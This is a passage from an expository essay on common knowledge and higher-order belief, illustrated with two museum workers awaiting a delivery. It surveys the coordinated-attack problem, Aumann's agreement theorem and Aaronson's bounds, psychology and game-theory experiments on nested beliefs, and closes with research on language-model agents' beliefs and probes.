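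The comparison can fail. In the earlier example of the notice with "the Rotterdam hour" on it, the old storekeeper might have told Mira that Tom understood the phrase, and told Tom that Mira did, without either knowing that the other had been told. A program in Mira's place would then have a rule for reading the phrase in its outer model but not in its inner one. It would conclude that Tom believes the crate comes at seven, but not that this is common knowledge.

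The Athenian agent has only two nested models, so it does not store the fiftieth-order belief that any fool believes that any fool believes … that Hipparchus is a traitor, with "any fool" appearing forty-nine times. But it has stored the conclusion that P is common knowledge, and the proof covers every order. If we add a rule for answering "yes" to any string of "any fool believes" followed by something the agent has marked as common knowledge, it can answer at the fiftieth order almost as easily as at the fifth.

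An agent that could also act on these answers would tacitly believe the fiftieth-order proposition, much as Lederman tacitly believes that there aren't exactly 5,318 unicorns. The stored conclusion would be the basic belief Lederman asked for. Without the extra rule, the agent can't work out what follows at the fiftieth order, although Cranefield and colleagues can.

The shortcut lets the agent form high-order beliefs with little computation, but the agent must first check that the conditions hold. The work this takes depends on how much the two models contain, not on the order of the belief. The agent has to repeat the check whenever the scene changes in a way that might matter, for example if someone walks away before reading the inscription. Cranefield also spared the agent much of the work by telling it in advance which monuments carry public information and that other citizens share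 its rules. That last rule makes it much easier for the models to match, because it copies the agent's own rules into both. The rule is true if every citizen runs the same program, but otherwise the agent needs some way to find out how the others reason.

The rule that matters most for Mira and Tom is "I believe what I perceive." Once the program has copied it into both models, any fool believes whatever any fool perceives, and any fool takes this for granted about everyone else. This gives the agent ascribed rationality at every order it will need, without any evidence about the people around it. If the agent were at the kettle and had similar rules for notices, it would conclude that Tom believes the crate is coming at seven, and that Tom believes everyone else believes it, even if Tom had been thinking about the school play while he stared at the board.

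## Why can a clear message leave its hearers without a shared belief?

Suppose the manager's message about the crate couldn't have been clearer to her, but Tom doesn't turn up on Friday and the driver takes the crate away. Something went wrong between the message and Tom's beliefs, and there are four possibilities:

- **Lost message:** The manager sent a text, and Tom's phone had run out of battery.
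- **Different readings:** The message said "next Friday". Mira took that to mean in two days' time, and Tom took it to mean a week later.
- **Distrust:** Tom read the message and understood it, but the manager had got the last three delivery times wrong.
- **Unfinished reasoning:** Tom read the message, understood it and trusted it, but never worked out that he needed an earlier bus.

People fail to believe what they have reason to believe only when they haven't finished reasoning. If Tom's phone is dead, he has no reason to believe that a crate is coming, and more thinking won't give him one.

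### Lost messages

The classic problem about lost messages is the *coordinated attack*. Two generals are camped on opposite sides of an enemy army. If both attack at dawn, they win, but a general who attacks alone loses everything. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy sometimes captures. The eastern general sends word to attack at dawn. The message arrives, but she doesn't know that, so she won't risk an attack. The western general realises this and sends a confirmation. Now he doesn't know whether his confirmation arrived, and without it she will stay in camp. She could confirm that it did, but then she wouldn't know whether her new message had arrived.

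No number of messages is enough if the generals insist on a plan that never leaves one of them attacking alone. Suppose n is the smallest number of delivered messages after which such a plan has both generals attack. Whoever sends the last message can't tell whether it arrives, so she attacks either way. The other general must then attack even if it doesn't arrive, because otherwise the sender would attack alone. So both attack after n − 1 messages, which contradicts the assumption that n was the smallest number. Therefore n must be zero, which means the generals attack without any messages.

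Even faultless reasoning wouldn't help the generals. Each message that arrives adds one more level to what they know about each other's knowledge, but whoever sent the last message has no evidence of whether it arrived.

How serious the problem is depends on how good a reason the generals demand. Suppose the enemy captures one messenger in twenty. The eastern general could send one message and attack regardless, while the western general attacks only if he receives it. He never attacks alone, but she does one time in twenty. If a joint victory is worth 1 to her and attacking alone is worth −c, the plan is worth 0.95 − 0.05c, which is positive as long as c is below 19. She has good reason to believe that her message arrived, even though she doesn't know it. But if the enemy captures the messenger, the western general has no reason to believe that she will attack at dawn.

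### Different readings

Mira and Tom both receive the message that the crate is coming "next Friday", but it gives them reason to believe different things about when it will arrive. Mira also has reason to believe that Tom reads the phrase as she does, though he doesn't. If she asks him whether he is coming in early next Friday, he says yes, and they both go away more confident than before.

Lewis's argument needs people to have reason to believe that they share standards and background information. Campigotto (2020), in *Frames, reasoning, and the emergence of conventions*, shows that a weaker premise is enough. A *frame* is the bundle of concepts that a person uses to represent a situation. The model keeps three things apart: the situation A, person i's own view of A, and the view of A that i takes j to have. A is then a basis for common reason to believe x if, for all i and j in the group:

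- i has reason to believe that her own view of A is correct.
- Her view indicates x to her.
- Her view indicates to her that j has reason to believe the view she attributes to him.

Campigotto replaces the assumption of shared standards with the assumption that whenever i's own view indicates something to her, she has reason to believe that the view she attributes to j indicates the same thing to j. The endless list of reasons to believe x then follows by much the same steps as before, even if people are wrong about how others see the situation.

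In one of Campigotto's examples, Alice and Bob meet by chance in a bar and start meeting there every week. Alice thinks of Bob as a new friend and has no reason to suspect that he feels differently. Bob is in love with her, knows she isn't in love with him, and hopes she will change her mind. They have common reason to believe the meetings will go on, although Alice is wrong about why Bob comes.

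Campigotto's longer example is the relationship between Britain and its American colonies before the 1760s, following an account by the historian Jack Rakove, the political scientist Barry Weingast and others. The colonists believed long practice had given them a right to govern their own affairs. The British believed Parliament was supreme and let the colonies govern themselves for convenience, especially while France was a threat. Both concluded that the arrangement should continue, and each assumed the other saw it the same way. For decades nothing happened to correct them. Then France lost the Seven Years' War, and Parliament passed the Sugar Act of 1764 and the Stamp Act of 1765 to help pay for the war. The taxes were fairly small, but the colonists thought them unlawful, and the British took the colonists' protests for disloyalty.

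So people who read a situation differently can still share a belief about what to do, as long as their reasons for it don't matter. Mira and Tom don't share one, because they take "next Friday" to mean different mornings.

The boundary between different readings and unfinished reasoning isn't always sharp. Campigotto, following the economist Michael Bacharach, holds that people can't have beliefs about something that their frame leaves out. If Tom thinks of the notice purely as news about a crate, he may never think about his bus. He then lacks a reason to believe that he needs an earlier bus only if we count his habits of attention among his standards of reasoning. Otherwise, he has the reason and misses it. It seems better not to count them, because he knows when his bus arrives and would see the problem at once if anyone mentioned it.

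### Telling, promising and distrust

The generals would do better to meet in the same tent, but even there one could fail to notice the other. The philosopher J. L. Austin offered a reason to think that conversation can rule this out. Telling, warning and promising are *illocutionary acts*, things that people do in saying something. In lectures published in 1962, Austin held that performing such an act involves "the securing of uptake", meaning that the hearer must understand what the speaker means and what kind of act it is. For example, a guard who shouts "Fire!" at a man who can't hear him through headphones has only tried to warn him.

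If Austin was right, and we read him strongly, two people who are talking can achieve iterated common knowledge. The argument needs two assumptions:

- U1: A speaker has told a hearer something only if the hearer knows that the speaker has told her.
- U2: A speaker who intentionally tells a hearer something knows that the hearer knows this.

Let A be the fact that Tom has told Mira he will come in at seven on Friday. Suppose we replace "has reason to believe" with "knows" throughout Lewis's three conditions. The first condition then requires both Tom and Mira to know A. Mira knows it by U1, and Tom knows it by U2.

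The second condition requires that anyone who knows A thereby knows that both Tom and Mira know it. If Tom knows that he has told Mira, he thereby knows that she knows it, because he hasn't told her unless she knows. If Mira knows that he has told her, she thereby knows that he knows it, because by U2 he couldn't have told her without knowing that he had.

The third condition requires that anyone who knows A thereby knows p. If p is "Tom will come in at seven", the condition fails, because Mira can understand Tom perfectly without believing him.

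A promise avoids this difficulty if we choose p carefully. Suppose Tom promises Mira that he will come in at seven on Friday, and let p be "Tom has promised to come in on Friday morning". Anyone who knows about the promise knows p, whatever they think of Tom's reliability, because Tom made p true by promising. All three conditions hold, and it is common knowledge between Tom and Mira that he has promised.

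The same argument works for a statement if we let p be "Tom has said that he will come in on Friday morning". The promise is more useful because it puts Tom under an obligation, and that obligation is now common knowledge. But the argument doesn't show that it is common knowledge that he will be there, and that is what Mira wants to know before she sets her alarm.

A hearer can therefore understand a message perfectly and still distrust its sender. If the manager has got three delivery times wrong in a row, Tom may conclude that the crate probably won't come at seven, and his evidence may well support him. It also matters whether Tom thinks Mira trusts the manager. Suppose he trusts the manager completely but thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that Mira doesn't. He can then be at most 60 per cent confident that Mira will come, and since he needs to be more than two-thirds confident, he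 stays in bed. Distrust doesn't always remove a reason to believe, though. If Tom ignores the notice because of a grudge that he would admit has nothing to do with delivery times, his evidence and standards still support p, and he has failed to form a belief that he has reason to form.

U2 is the weaker of the two assumptions, because Tom may know only that he has *tried* to tell Mira. A defender of U2 could reply that, on Austin's view, Mira's understanding is part of the act of telling, not a later effect of it, so if Tom tells her intentionally, he must know that she has understood. But people can do something intentionally without knowing that they are succeeding. In an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson, a man presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies. He may doubt that the tenth is legible, but if it is, he made ten copies intentionally. Tom's position seems similar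 when he speaks to Mira over the noise of a kettle.

If U1 is false, we can't repair the argument by adding to A that Mira heard and understood. Mira may know that she understood Tom without knowing that he knows she did, so the second condition fails. She could nod, but then she would need to know that he had seen the nod and taken it as a sign of understanding. Even for two people at the same table, each confirmation would need another, as it does for the generals with their messengers.

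The eastern general's calculation makes it doubtful that sensible coordination requires common knowledge. People do coordinate sensibly by talking, but this supports Austin's view that talking can produce common knowledge only if such coordination requires it.

### Speaking to several people

A larger audience makes common knowledge harder to achieve. Suppose Tom promises Mira and Oskar, the night guard, that he will come in at seven. We might analyse this as two promises, one to Mira and one to Oskar, each with its own uptake. Mira then knows about both promises, but she doesn't know that Oskar knows about the one to her. We can add that Mira and Oskar each know about both promises. But common knowledge also requires Mira to know that Oskar knows that she knows about both, and no finite list of such additions is enough.

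The alternative is to treat the promise as a single act addressed to both people together. Tom has promised *them* only if each of them understands that he has promised them. Each person's understanding then includes the other's, so the second condition holds without a list.

This difference affects how much work people do. If the manager orders Mira and Oskar to load a hundred crates and each takes it as a separate order, two hundred crates leave the building. The manager intended to give one order to the two of them together, but each of them received an order of their own.

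### Confirming that someone has understood

Herbert Clark and his colleagues studied how people in conversation avoid exchanging confirmations forever, and called the process *grounding*. A speaker presents something, and the speaker and hearer look for evidence that the hearer has understood it well enough for their current purposes. If it's gossip, it may be enough that the hearer keeps looking interested, but if it's a phone number, people often repeat the digits.

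A confirmation must be understood too, which could restart the generals' regress. Clark and Edward Schaefer proposed in 1989 that people expect each confirmation to need weaker evidence than the last. Mira says "Friday at seven", Tom repeats "seven", Mira nods, and neither looks for evidence that Tom has understood the nod. This falls short of iterated common knowledge, but it is usually enough for them to act on.

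Some replies are evidence of what a listener has concluded as well as what he has heard. If Tom says "uh-huh", Mira learns that he is probably listening. If he says "seven", she learns that he heard the hour. If he says "Then I'll have to get the early bus", she learns that he has drawn the conclusion she was worried he would miss. Only this last reply gives her much reason to think he will form the belief that matters on Friday. She can now expect him at work because of what he has worked out aloud, rather than relying on her general opinion of how well he concentrates.

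### Reasoning that nobody finishes

Suppose now that every message arrives, Mira and Tom read each one the same way, and they trust each other completely. They may still need a lot of reasoning to get from what they have heard to a shared belief. Economists and computer scientists have measured how much reasoning this takes, starting from a theorem that Robert Aumann proved in 1976.

The theorem concerns two people who have the same *prior* (they assign the same probabilities before they learn anything) and who update those probabilities by Bayes' rule. If their updated probabilities for an event are common knowledge between them, those probabilities are equal, so the two people can't "agree to disagree" even if they have learnt quite different things.

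For the proof, let S be the smallest set of possibilities commonly known to contain the truth. If Mira's probability for the event is common knowledge, it must be the same whichever possibility in S is true. It therefore equals the event's probability given S. The same is true of Tom's probability, so the two are equal.

Two people can each know the other's opinion and still disagree, as Aumann showed with an example involving four numbers. In our version, a crate is marked with a number from 1 to 4, all equally likely, and it contains glass if the number is 1 or 4. Mira has learnt only whether the number is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Tom has learnt only whether it is 4. Both know what kind of thing the other has learnt. The number is in fact 1.

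Mira thinks the chance of glass is a half, because the number is either 1 or 2. Tom thinks it is a third, because the number is 1, 2 or 3. Each can work out the other's opinion, and they still disagree. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because Tom doesn't know that Mira knows his opinion. For all he knows, the number is 3. If it were, Mira would think it might be 4, in which case Tom would be certain the crate contained glass.

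Now let them take turns to announce their opinions, without giving any evidence:

1. Mira says "a half". Tom learns nothing, since she would have said this whatever the number was.
2. Tom says "a third". If the number were 4, he would have said "certain", so it is now public that it isn't 4.
3. Mira says "a half" again. If the number were 3, she would have worked that out from Tom's announcement and said "zero". So the number is 1 or 2.
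4. Tom says "a half", and they agree.

Mira's second announcement repeats her first word for word, but it gives Tom new evidence. If he takes it for repetition, he will go on saying "a third" even though everything he has heard supports "a half". He understood the message and trusts Mira, so he lacks only a piece of reasoning. Like the muddy children, he also needs ascribed rationality. If he suspects that Mira wasn't listening when he said "a third", he learns nothing from her second "a half".

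A conversation about something more complicated than a crate might take much longer. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, set out to show that this is why honest, rational people can disagree, and found that it isn't. Suppose that two people with the same prior want to estimate some quantity between 0 and 1, such as the probability of an event, and take turns to announce their current estimates. They will agree to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ by the lights of their shared prior, after at most

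- 1/(δε²) messages.

The bound is 1,000 messages if ε and δ are both 0.1, and 8 if both are 0.5. It doesn't depend on how much the two people know.

The proof tracks the square of each person's estimate, averaged over everything the prior allows. As long as they disagree by more than ε with probability at least δ, each announcement leaves the listener's average square more than δε² above the speaker's. The estimates lie between 0 and 1, so the average square can't exceed 1, and there can be at most 1/(δε²) such announcements. Aaronson also showed that the number of messages stays of the same order if people announce only whether their estimate is "high", "medium" or "low" compared with that of someone who had heard only the conversation.

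But to compute the next estimate she will tell Tom, Mira must work out which facts would have led him to say everything he has said so far, given what he had heard from her. If the relevant facts fill 10,000 bits, there are 2^10,000 possible states of the world. Aaronson therefore looked at people with limited computing power who can calculate the quantity of interest for any given state of the world, and can draw random samples of the states that either of them would have considered possible before the conversation began.

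Such people can't follow the original procedure efficiently. If Mira has to say "high" when her estimate is above a threshold, and the estimate is extremely close to that threshold, she may need an astronomical number of samples to know what to say. Aaronson solves this by having everyone add a little random noise to their announcements, which hides tiny errors. The noise at most doubles the bound on the number of messages, to 2/(δε²).

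Before the conversation, each person builds a tree of samples. Mira imagines many things that Tom might know. For each of them, she imagines many things that Tom would then think she might know, and so on, with one level for each message in the conversation. Every extra level multiplies the number of samples. The total number of calls to the two basic operations is

- exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶).

This bound doesn't depend on how much the two people know either, but it is enormous. With ε and δ both a half, the conversation has at most 16 messages, but Aaronson calculates that the simulation takes more than 2^36,864 calls, compared with roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe.

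Aaronson still concludes that complexity isn't a fundamental barrier to agreement. The figure is the amount of computation one procedure needs, which doesn't rule out a faster one. Computer scientists often find that the first procedure for a problem is hopelessly slow and later ones are much faster, and Aaronson conjectures that the exponent can be reduced. The procedure also meets a very high standard, since even an observer with unlimited computing power who saw everything the two people knew and a transcript of their conversation could hardly tell them from perfect Bayesians.

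These are fair points about whether agreement is possible in principle, but Tom has to reason with the procedures he has. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) adds that the basic operations Aaronson counts might be hard to compute. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that Aaronson's results leave open when people can reach agreement with a reasonable amount of computation and when the estimate they agree on is close to correct. Agreement alone is easy to reach. As Aaronson notes, two people who ignore all their evidence and both say "a third" agree before either has sent a message.

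Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, extends this approach to groups of people and AI systems that have to agree about several objectives and may start with different priors. If the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power, they will probably reach approximate agreement in a time that grows in proportion to D, the number of possible states of the task. Nayebi also considers agents with limited computing power, who can evaluate an objective in any given state, sample from one another's beliefs, and exchange noisy messages. They will probably agree too, but the time the theorem allows for this grows exponentially with D. A task described by twenty yes-or-no questions has about a million states, which would make the guarantee useless in practice. Aaronson's bound doesn't grow with the number of states, probably in large part because those agents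 share a prior from the start.

The published version of *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) draws attention to rare states in which mistakes are very harmful. Agents who learn about a large task from limited samples tend to miss these states. They could therefore agree about nearly everything they have examined but share no belief about the cases that matter most. Nayebi recommends concentrating oversight on safety-critical cases instead of spreading it evenly.

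Much of the work in Aaronson's procedure is inferring what people know from their opinions alone. In conversation, people can also state their evidence. If Mira says "The number is 1 or 2", Tom can correct his estimate without having to work out why she said "a half" twice. If she says "Your usual bus gets here at nine", he needn't discover the problem for himself. But she will think to tell him this only if she has noticed that he might not have worked it out, which requires a belief about his beliefs.

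## How far do people get from public evidence to beliefs about beliefs?

Mira will warn Tom about his bus only if she has thought about what he has and hasn't worked out. Lewis expected people to form only the first few orders of belief about one another, and psychologists and economists have since tried to measure how many orders people form. The most direct evidence comes from De Freitas and colleagues, who asked people whether someone holds a nested belief, and whether such beliefs make sense at a depth nobody could follow.

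### A car crash and a coffee spill

In the first of their two studies, 60 people read short stories about Edward and Sally. In one story, a car crashes in front of the garden that the two neighbours share. The story had three versions:

- In the public version, Edward and Sally are talking in the garden, and the crash happens right in front of them.
- In the asymmetrical version, Edward is there without Sally. Her roommate sees the crash from a window, phones Sally, and mentions that Edward saw it. Edward doesn't know about the call.
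- In the reciprocal version, the roommate then goes outside and tells Edward all about the call.

Two other stories, about a rude gesture on a train and an embarrassing ringtone, had the same three versions. Each participant read all three stories, one in each version.

With the story still in view, participants rated how certain they were that Edward was thinking various thoughts. The simplest was "A car crash just happened." The next was "Sally knows I'm aware of the car crash", which has two *embeddings*, or layers of knowing inside the thought. Edward's own thinking adds another layer, so this is a third-order belief. These were the average ratings, out of 100, when the crash was public:

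| Embeddings in Edward's thought | Order of belief | Average certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | first | 87.7 |
| 2 | third | 76.2 |
| 4 | fifth | 74.1 |
| 6 | seventh | 72.5 |

Certainty fell by 11.5 points between the first order and the third, but by only 3.7 points over the next four orders. Participants seem to have decided that the crash was public and answered from that, since certainty should have kept falling steeply if they had worked through the layers one at a time and lost track of a few. The longer thoughts began with the same words as the shorter ones, so some participants may just have repeated their previous rating. But in the reciprocal version, where Edward has grounds for the third-order belief and nothing higher, participants were less willing to attribute fifth- and seventh-order beliefs to him, which suggests that at least some of them were following the layers.

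Participants then saw a thought with eighteen embeddings, which starts "Sally knows that I'm aware that she realizes that I understand" and continues for several lines. Three imaginary commentators, Art, Bart and Hart, all find it difficult to think about. Art is sure that Edward and Sally know, however many layers we add, Bart is sure that they don't, and Hart has no idea. When the event was public, 63.3 per cent of participants agreed with Art, compared with 23.3 per cent in the asymmetrical version.

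De Freitas and colleagues meant this question to show whether people think Edward has *reason to believe* the long sentence. The wording doesn't quite do that, because Art's view is that Edward and Sally know, with no mention of reasons. A participant who agrees with Art might think that Edward has good evidence for the sentence or, like Lederman, that he tacitly believes it. Either way, most participants accepted a nested proposition that they couldn't follow.

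The second study used cartoons, in case people struggle with nested sentences more than with the states of mind they describe. Edward and Sally were now security guards in a library where a student spills coffee, and 57 people watched four versions of the story. In the public version, the guards stand in the open and see both the spill and each other. In the private version, each sees the spill from a different aisle and can't see the other. In the reciprocal version, each secretly peeps through the shelves and sees the other looking at the spill. The doubly reciprocal version adds security footage, which shows each guard that the other was peeping.

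When the spill was public, participants were almost as confident that Edward held third-, fifth- and seventh-order beliefs as that he knew about the spill. This time 89.5 per cent agreed with Art about the public version, compared with 17.5 per cent about the private one. Perhaps people recognise that an event is public more easily when they see it than when they read about it, though the two studies also used different events and recruited people from different websites.

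### Losing layers and adding them

De Freitas and colleagues propose that people combine a limited ability to think about nested beliefs with an intuitive sense that an event is public. This sense is much like the single self-referring thought in the fixed-point definition, and people can infer a nested belief from it when they need one.

Their proposal allows for two kinds of mistake. In *recursion collapse*, a person loses track of the layers and mistakes a deeply nested state of knowledge for a simpler one, so they lack beliefs they have reason to hold. For example, Mira might have evidence that Tom knows that she knows about the crate, but retain only that Tom knows about it. In *recursion extrapolation*, a person adds layers that the evidence doesn't support. Mira would do this if she learnt about the crate from a sealed envelope and assumed that Tom was expecting her.

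The evidence for extrapolation is fairly good. When both guards saw the spill privately, neither had any reason to think that the other knew about it. Participants' certainty about Edward's higher-order beliefs should have been close to zero, but it averaged between 30.2 and 35.5. De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that some of this may come from people's reluctance to use the ends of a scale. They also admit that De Freitas and Pinker made the same mistake while designing the second study, when they assumed that one character's knowledge about the other supported two embeddings. Huang caught the error, but the study still had no question about a single embedding, which would have separated the private version from the reciprocal one.

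Extrapolation can also be a sensible guess. A child who learns a new word from one adult will usually be right to assume that other people know it too, even though it could be a word only her family uses.

The evidence for collapse is weaker. In the first study, the responses of a perfect reasoner uniquely explained 37.4 per cent of the variation among the average ratings, and a steady decline with depth explained another 4.9 per cent. In the second, the decline's share was 0.18 per cent. (The two patterns overlap, so these figures probably understate both.)

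An experiment by Bio and Khemlani shows more clearly how people drop a layer of belief. They gave 36 participants premises such as "Amari believes that Riley believes that the animal is a buzzard" and asked what follows. In 69 per cent of cases, participants accepted that Amari believes it's a buzzard. This doesn't follow, though it may often be a reasonable guess, since two people looking at the same bird tend to agree about it. Participants also missed valid conclusions. If Amari *knows* that Riley *knows* that it's a buzzard, then Amari should know this too, but participants rejected that conclusion in a third of their answers.

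### Judging Edward and being Edward

Participants in both studies by De Freitas and colleagues judged characters in a story, so the results measure which beliefs people attribute to others. They don't show what participants would have believed if they had seen the crash themselves.

This matters because the participants had advantages that Mira and Tom lack. The stories included only who saw what, and the first study's participants could look back at the text. Above all, somebody asked them the question, whereas nobody at the kettle asks Tom whether Mira knows that he has read the notice. A person might answer correctly about Edward and still never think about what the colleague next to them knows.

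The question was literally whether Edward was *thinking* each thought. Somebody who has just watched a car crash is surely not thinking that Sally understands that he realises that she knows he is aware of it. Participants who gave this thought a high rating must have been judging what Edward would accept if he considered it. Their ratings are therefore closer to measuring tacit belief, or reasons to believe, than beliefs Edward had explicitly formed.

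Earlier experiments asked people what they would do themselves. In one that De Freitas and colleagues describe, participants imagined being one of two hunters who can catch large prey together or small prey alone. They chose the joint hunt more often when a smoke signal announced the large prey publicly than when the hunters had learnt of it through a series of one-way messages. But a public signal might trigger cooperation directly, as the full moon does for corals. One method measures judgements about other people's beliefs and the other measures choices, so neither directly shows a witness forming a higher-order belief.

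### Effort and working memory

If people tracked one another's beliefs automatically, it wouldn't matter much that nobody asks Mira about Tom. In 2010 the psychologists Kovács, Téglás and Endress argued that adults do this even when the beliefs are irrelevant to their task. *A Second Look at Automatic Theory of Mind* describes 13 experiments that reproduced their findings but traced them to inconsistencies in the timing of an attention check. This removes one reason to think that people track beliefs automatically, though it doesn't prove that they never do.

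Other experiments suggest that people draw on their own knowledge by reflex and need effort to take a speaker's point of view into account. Suppose Tom asks Mira to pass him "the small box", but he can't see the smallest box in front of her. She has to stop herself from reaching for it and work out which one he means. *Reflexively mindblind* (2010) reported two experiments on how well people used a speaker's intentions to interpret instructions. People with lower working memory capacity, meaning that they could hold and use less information at once, did this less well. People also did worse when a second task demanded their attention. Some psychologists have questioned whether tasks like these measure theory of mind or just selective attention, since a listener can often succeed by ignoring whatever the speaker can't see.

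Bio and Khemlani also cite an experiment by Schneider and colleagues that used a different task. In the classic version of that task, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. In the experiment, adults with no other task moved their eyes as if tracking the absent person's false belief, but adults doing a second task at the same time showed no sign of this. Tom's daydream about the school play could similarly affect what he believes about Mira.

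On Bio and Khemlani's theory, people imagine a possible situation and attach a mental tag showing who believes in it. A belief about a belief is one tagged situation inside another, and keeping several of these apart uses up working memory. Bio and Khemlani hold that working memory is the only limit on how deeply people can nest beliefs, though they didn't measure anyone's. Their experiments tested whether people attach the wrong tags, with problems like this one:

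- Taylor is in the study, and the library is locked.
- Taylor knows that if there is a globe in the library, the password is "pear".
- There is a globe in the library.

It follows that the password is "pear", but not that Taylor knows it. Participants who conclude that Taylor knows it make what Bio and Khemlani call an *omniscience error*. They add the globe to their picture of what Taylor knows instead of keeping it in a separate picture of the facts.

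In the first experiment, 44 per cent of answers contained this error. That figure is inflated, because half the problems put Taylor in the open library, where anyone would expect Taylor to see the globe. The figure was 33 per cent when the library was locked, and 17 per cent in a later version where participants were told outright that Taylor didn't know about the globe. Participants in these experiments built their answers from buttons that included "knows that" and "believes that", which may have prompted the error. When other participants typed their answers freely, 13 per cent of answers contained it.

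Even the lower figures matter for ascribed rationality. Mira can easily combine the notice with what she knows about Tom's bus, and then assume that Tom has done the same. If people sometimes credit Taylor with a conclusion that Taylor had no way of reaching, they will surely make the same mistake about Tom, who has all the information he needs but hasn't put it together.

### Orders of reasoning in games

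Economists have measured how many layers of beliefs about beliefs people use when their own money is at stake. *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality* (Kneeland, 2015) measures this with a set of *ring games*, in which four players each choose one of three actions. The earnings of players 1, 2 and 3 each depend on their own choice and the next player's, and player 4's earnings depend on his own choice and player 1's.

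Player 4 has one action that pays best whatever player 1 does, so he can choose it without any beliefs about the other players. Player 3 can work out her best action if she believes that player 4 is rational, meaning that he chooses what pays best given his beliefs. Player 2 also has to believe that player 3 believes player 4 is rational, and player 1 has to believe that player 2 believes that player 3 believes it.

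According to Kneeland's supplement to the paper, 116 people played eight such games for cash and spent at least 90 seconds on each. They took each of the four positions in two games that differed only in player 4's earnings. If someone in player 1's position changes her choice because player 4's earnings have changed, she has presumably reasoned all the way round the ring. Kneeland found that:

- 93 per cent were rational.
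- 71 per cent were rational and believed that others were.
- 44 per cent were rational and also held second-order beliefs that others were.
- 22 per cent were rational and held such beliefs to at least the third order.

Everyone could see all the earnings tables, so a shortage of public information doesn't explain the decline. But a player might stop after two steps either because she can't reason further or because she doubts that the others will. Friedenberg, Kets and Kneeland (2016), in *Bounded Reasoning*, separate these explanations. In their example, a player chooses between two actions. The first pays him 18 if his opponent is rational, but 2 if she picks whichever row of her table contains her lucky number, 6. The second pays 16 in both cases. If he is sure that she is rational, he should take the first. If he thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that she goes by her lucky number,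 the first is worth only 0.8 × 18 + 0.2 × 2 = 14.8 on average, so he should take the second. That choice makes him look like a shallow thinker, although he made it by reasoning carefully about how she might play.

Such a player still responds when his opponent's earnings change, whereas someone who hasn't thought about how the opponent chooses has no reason to. Friedenberg and colleagues used this difference to reanalyse Kneeland's data and found that 47 per cent of the people who had seemed limited to one or two orders could reason further. Many people can therefore form higher-order beliefs but lack confidence in others, as Mira lacks confidence in Tom if he has missed three notices this month.

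In *Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control*, Chen, Fong and Lin (2023) removed these doubts by having 293 participants play against computers, which they were told were fully rational. They also played against choices that other participants had made earlier. The games were ring games and a two-person version of the number-guessing game, in which each player tries to match a fixed fraction of the other's number. In this version, fully rational players both pick 1, the lowest number allowed.

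In the ring games, the top category required the right choice in every position. Fifteen per cent of participants reached it against the recorded human choices, and 25 per cent did against the computers. In the guessing games the figure rose from 16 to 30 per cent. So doubts about other people hold some players back. But even with a guarantee that their opponents were rational, at least seven in ten fell short of the top category in each kind of game, because they still didn't draw the conclusions themselves. Chen and colleagues also cite an experiment by Jin (2021), in which about half of the people who stopped at the second or third order had reached the limit of their ability.

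They found no significant link between performance and short-term memory, which is some evidence against the idea that working memory is the only limit. But short-term memory involves only storing information, while working memory also involves using it, so a different memory test might have given a different result. People did better if they were good at resisting tempting wrong answers or at reasoning backwards from the end of a game.

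Treating any of these percentages as a fixed fact about people would be a mistake. Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues (2020) warn in *Higher Orders of Rationality and the Structure of Games* that the choice of game can invalidate a person's measured order. Chen and colleagues found that 38 per cent of people showed the same order in both kinds of game against computers, when chance alone would give about 33 per cent. They also cite a finding by Lim and Xiong that more than three-quarters of participants changed their choices between two identical ring games. This is a serious problem for Kneeland's method, which treats a change of choice as a sign of reasoning about what has changed.

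Still, people find ring games much harder than questions about Edward and Sally. The two kinds of experiment differ in many ways, but part of the reason is probably that people can't use the shortcut in ring games. Once we see that a car crash is public, every further layer has the same content, so the answer is "yes" at any depth. In a ring game, we need a new calculation for each layer, because we have to work out what player 4 will do before we can work out how player 3 will respond. Mira faces both kinds of problem. She can see at once that the notice is public, and so accept that Tom knows that she knows about the crate. But whether he will be there at seven depends on what he does with that knowledge, and to work that out she has to think about his bus.

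## Do language-model agents miss beliefs they have been given reasons to form?

Suppose the museum assigns the Friday delivery to two software agents, each running on a large language model. One must book a porter for seven and the other must unlock the loading door, and the crate gets in only if both do their part. The manager sends one message about the delivery, addressed to both agents. Its text goes into each agent's *prompt*, the text a model receives before it answers.

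Text in a prompt gives a language model evidence, just as the notice gave Tom evidence while he was thinking about the school play, but the model may not use it. Nothing interrupts the model partway through the prompt, as a phone call might interrupt a person reading a notice, and every word is available when it answers. Its answer still needn't depend on every word.

### What could count as a belief

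Researchers look for a model's beliefs in three ways. They can ask it questions, observe its choices, or train a *probe*, a simple statistical tool that predicts some fact from the numbers computed inside the network as it processes a prompt.

If a belief is whatever guides an agent's actions, choices seem the best evidence of the three. But choices also depend on goals and strategy. An agent that books the porter for nine may have missed that the porter is needed earlier, or it may be avoiding an early-morning surcharge.

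Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, deal with this by comparing many answers about the same fact. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. The facts in question included whether a patient has kidney disease and whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf. For each case they asked the model 16 separate questions, some for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to take a bet at given odds. They then tested whether one number per case, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, could predict answers they had held back.

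For the most capable models, predictions based on that number put cases in the right order 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weak models. In the best models, the probability a model stated when asked had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of the full set of answers. So asking a capable model is a fairly good way to find out what will guide its choices, at least about a yes-or-no fact. None of the questions was about what somebody else believes.

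Smolin and Wilder had two models write five different lines of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each. About half of the variation in the answers came from which line of reasoning the model had written before answering. Two agents running the same model could therefore get the same message and end up believing different things.

What a probe finds in a model can also differ from what the model says. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (May 2026), Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B on games with hidden facts, such as an opponent's habits or the card in another player's hand. In four of five comparisons, a probe recovered the hidden fact more accurately than the model did when asked. The exception was a secret word, which required a different kind of probe.

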